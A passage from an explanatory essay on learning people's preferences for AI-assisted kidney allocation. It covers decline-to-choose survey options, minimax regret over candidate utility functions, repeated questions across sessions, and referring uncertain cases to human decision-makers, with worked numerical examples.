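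Fang and colleagues report that this consistently improved results on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge. However, their threshold labels came from other AI models' scores, which add information about each response's quality. Some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from better estimates of the spread. Fang and colleagues also report that a 2025 study by Frick, which did not use thresholds, found that a model with means and spreads performed about as well as Bradley–Terry.

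None of these methods can identify the missing attribute. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend manually examining the options with large spreads, which leads back to asking people for their reasons.

### Letting people decline to choose

In a forced-choice survey, a participant who cannot decide still has to pick a patient. Suppose a participant allowed to flip a coin would do so 80% of the time when shown a certain pair, and would pick patient A 15% of the time and patient B 5% of the time. McElfresh and colleagues consider two ways this participant might respond without the coin. The participant might pick at random whenever they would have flipped it, or might reconsider until they favour one patient.

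| What the person does when forced | Chance of choosing A | Utility difference the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 55% | 0.2 |
| Reconsiders until one patient wins | 75% | 1.1 |

If each year of waiting has a weight of 0.2, the learner would infer a preference worth one year of waiting in the first case and five and a half years in the second. The data would not show in either case that the person usually preferred not to choose. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forced choices may be unfair to some patients, such as those who drink only slightly more than others.

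Their remedy is to treat "flip a coin" as a third response with its own score. The probability of each response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three responses. In the version for people who flip a coin when patients are nearly equal, the scores are

A: *u*(A) − *u*(B)  B: *u*(B) − *u*(A)  coin: λ

The person in the example fits this model with a utility difference of 0.55 and a λ of about 2.2. The learner can then represent both the slight leaning towards A and the strong reluctance to act on it.

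This version predicted answers slightly better than the standard logistic model. For the median participant in their larger survey, it gave a typical probability of about 43% to each new answer, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing among three responses.

A coin flip also doesn't show why the person declined to choose. A survey could offer separate answers for "these patients are equal", "I cannot compare them" and "I need to know something else", and ask people who choose the last one what they need to know. The four interview participants who wanted more information would then have named the missing attributes. But people can also use these options to avoid hard questions, and the survey would then collect less information about the cases where a hospital most needs guidance. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people often did not want to "play god"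 in moral situations and preferred someone or something else to take responsibility.

### Keeping several utility functions

When the answers are compatible with several sets of weights, the learner can keep them all and choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the utility lost by not choosing the best option. Computer scientists such as Craig Boutilier have applied this rule, called minimax regret, to preference elicitation. Phebe Vayanos and colleagues have also used it to decide which question to ask next.

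For example, let patient A have 3 dependents and 1 year of waiting, and let patient B have no dependents and 5 years. Suppose that two sets of weights fit the person's answers so far:

| Weights for dependents and waiting | *u*(A) | *u*(B) | Regret if A gets the kidney | Regret if B gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
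| Worst case | | | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The rule gives the kidney to B, because the most the person could lose from that choice is 0.1. It ignores how likely each set of weights is. A learner that was 95% sure of the first set would expect less regret from choosing A (0.045) than from choosing B (0.095).

The result also depends on the scale of the utilities. Weights of 3 and 2 express the same trade-off as 0.3 and 0.2, but they raise the regret from choosing B to 1.0, and the rule switches to A. So the learner first has to put all the candidates on a common scale, for instance by making each set of weights add up to 1.

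The guarantee holds only if the person's true utility function is in the set. Suppose the first set of weights is right for dependents and waiting, but the person also subtracts 2 points because B keeps missing dialysis appointments, which the learner doesn't know. Giving B the kidney then loses 2.1 points of utility, more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.1. An interaction between features can also break the guarantee. If A is young and the person gives each dependent of a young patient a weight of 0.9, A's utility is 2.9 and choosing B loses 1.9 points. Further questions about dependents and waiting would shrink the set and lower the guaranteed maximum loss, but the guarantee would still be false.

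One careless answer can also remove the true weights from the set. If each answer has a 6% chance of being careless, the chance that 30 answers include no careless ones is only about 16%. The learner therefore has to tolerate some contradictions, which leaves a larger set and a weaker guarantee.

In 2023, Johnston and colleagues, including Vayanos, used a robust elicitation algorithm of this kind with online workers, with priority among COVID-19 patients as the test case. Keswani and colleagues describe this line of work as asking people to compare whole allocation policies that differ in their effects on utility and welfare. Comparing policies avoids having to list everything that might matter about a patient. But people may care about something a policy's description leaves out, such as how the policy treats patients with disabilities, and then the true utility function is again outside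 the set.

### Repeating questions over time

A set of weights that fits all of a person's answers describes them well only if their preferences stayed the same throughout. Researchers can check this by asking the same question twice in one session and again in another. Suppose that two people each choose patient A 60% of the time overall, but only one of them has changed:

| | Fixed preferences | Changed preferences |
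|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A in the first session | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of choosing A in the second session | 60% | 30% |
| Two answers in the same session differ | 48% | 30% |
| Answers from different sessions differ | 48% | 66% |

If a person's answers to a repeated pair vary only because of noise, they should differ as often within a session as between sessions, while a real change in preference would make them differ more often between sessions. The 2026 study by Keswani and colleagues allows this comparison because it repeated pairs both within and between sessions. But even five sessions provide only 30 same-session repeats per person, so the estimate for any one person would be rough. People who remember their answer from earlier in a session would also differ less within that session, which could look like a real change between sessions. This is one reason the researchers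 shuffled the layout each time.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a similar result for groups of people. If two people disagree with each other more often than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, the gap measures stable differences between people. The paper also shows why a survey may need both repeated questions and an option to decline. The table gives three possible explanations for an even split between two patients in a forced-choice survey.

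| Explanation for the even split | How often a person's two answers differ | Share who decline when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks one or the other inconsistently | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups have firm, opposite views | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody is willing to choose | 50% | 100% |

Repeating questions cannot on its own separate the first explanation from the third, and letting people decline cannot on its own separate the first from the second. The proof assumes that people who would rather decline pick at random when forced to choose, but the kidney data suggest that many of them lean towards one patient, which would make real answers harder to interpret. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. For one question in the simulation, their formula requires about 9,000 people to answer twice to guarantee a 95% chance of the right diagnosis, although the method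 was already reliable there with 64 or fewer.

When a person's answers differ between sessions, the difference alone doesn't show whether they reconsidered or were just tired, so it's still unclear whether the learner should rely on the earlier or the later answers. Keswani and colleagues discuss methods for handling changing preferences and noisy answers, and point out that a researcher has to know the cause of the inconsistency before choosing a method. They also suggest showing people their inconsistencies. A researcher could go further and ask which answer the person stands by and why, although some people will defend whichever answer they gave last.

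The problem is large enough to matter for prediction. For participants with unstable answers and unstable models, one type of neural network had an error rate on new questions 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. Many participants do not complete repeated sessions, however. Of the 1,227 people in the study who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stay to the end may also be unusually patient or careful.

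### Handing uncertain cases back to people

A system can decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. It might refer a case when the predicted probability of a choice is close to 50%, when the candidate utility functions disagree greatly, or when people often declined to choose between similar patients. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule for groups: ask for more information if many people decline, fit separate models if people have stable disagreements, and otherwise treat the differences as noise.

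This would suit most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight. Six said explicitly that a person should make the final decision.

Referral works best when a case is hard because of a missing fact that a doctor can look up, and less well when the model is confident and wrong. If a doctor would rule out a patient because of missed appointments that aren't in the model's data, the model may give that patient a 98% chance of being chosen and never refer the case. A hospital could catch some of these errors by also having people review a random sample of the confident decisions.

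One objection to referral is that it gives people back the work that the model was meant to take over. If the system refers 20% of a committee's 500 cases, the committee still has to decide 100, probably the hardest ones. People also change their answers most often in cases like these, so a human decision may be no more reliable than the model's.

Referring decisions to people also burdens them emotionally. One interview participant liked the idea that they could "do what the computer says, and not have to feel regret or guilt". Referral would give this person the decisions most likely to cause guilt. If the system also displayed its own recommendation, the person might accept it without providing any real oversight.

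The objection is more serious for some decisions than for others. A hospital committee with a few hard cases a week can discuss each one, as it would have to do without a model. A national kidney exchange cannot ask people about every possible combination of swaps, but it can ask them in advance how to rank the kinds of patient for which the model's ranking is uncertain. A self-driving car has no time to ask anyone, so its designers have to settle the uncertain cases before it is on the road.
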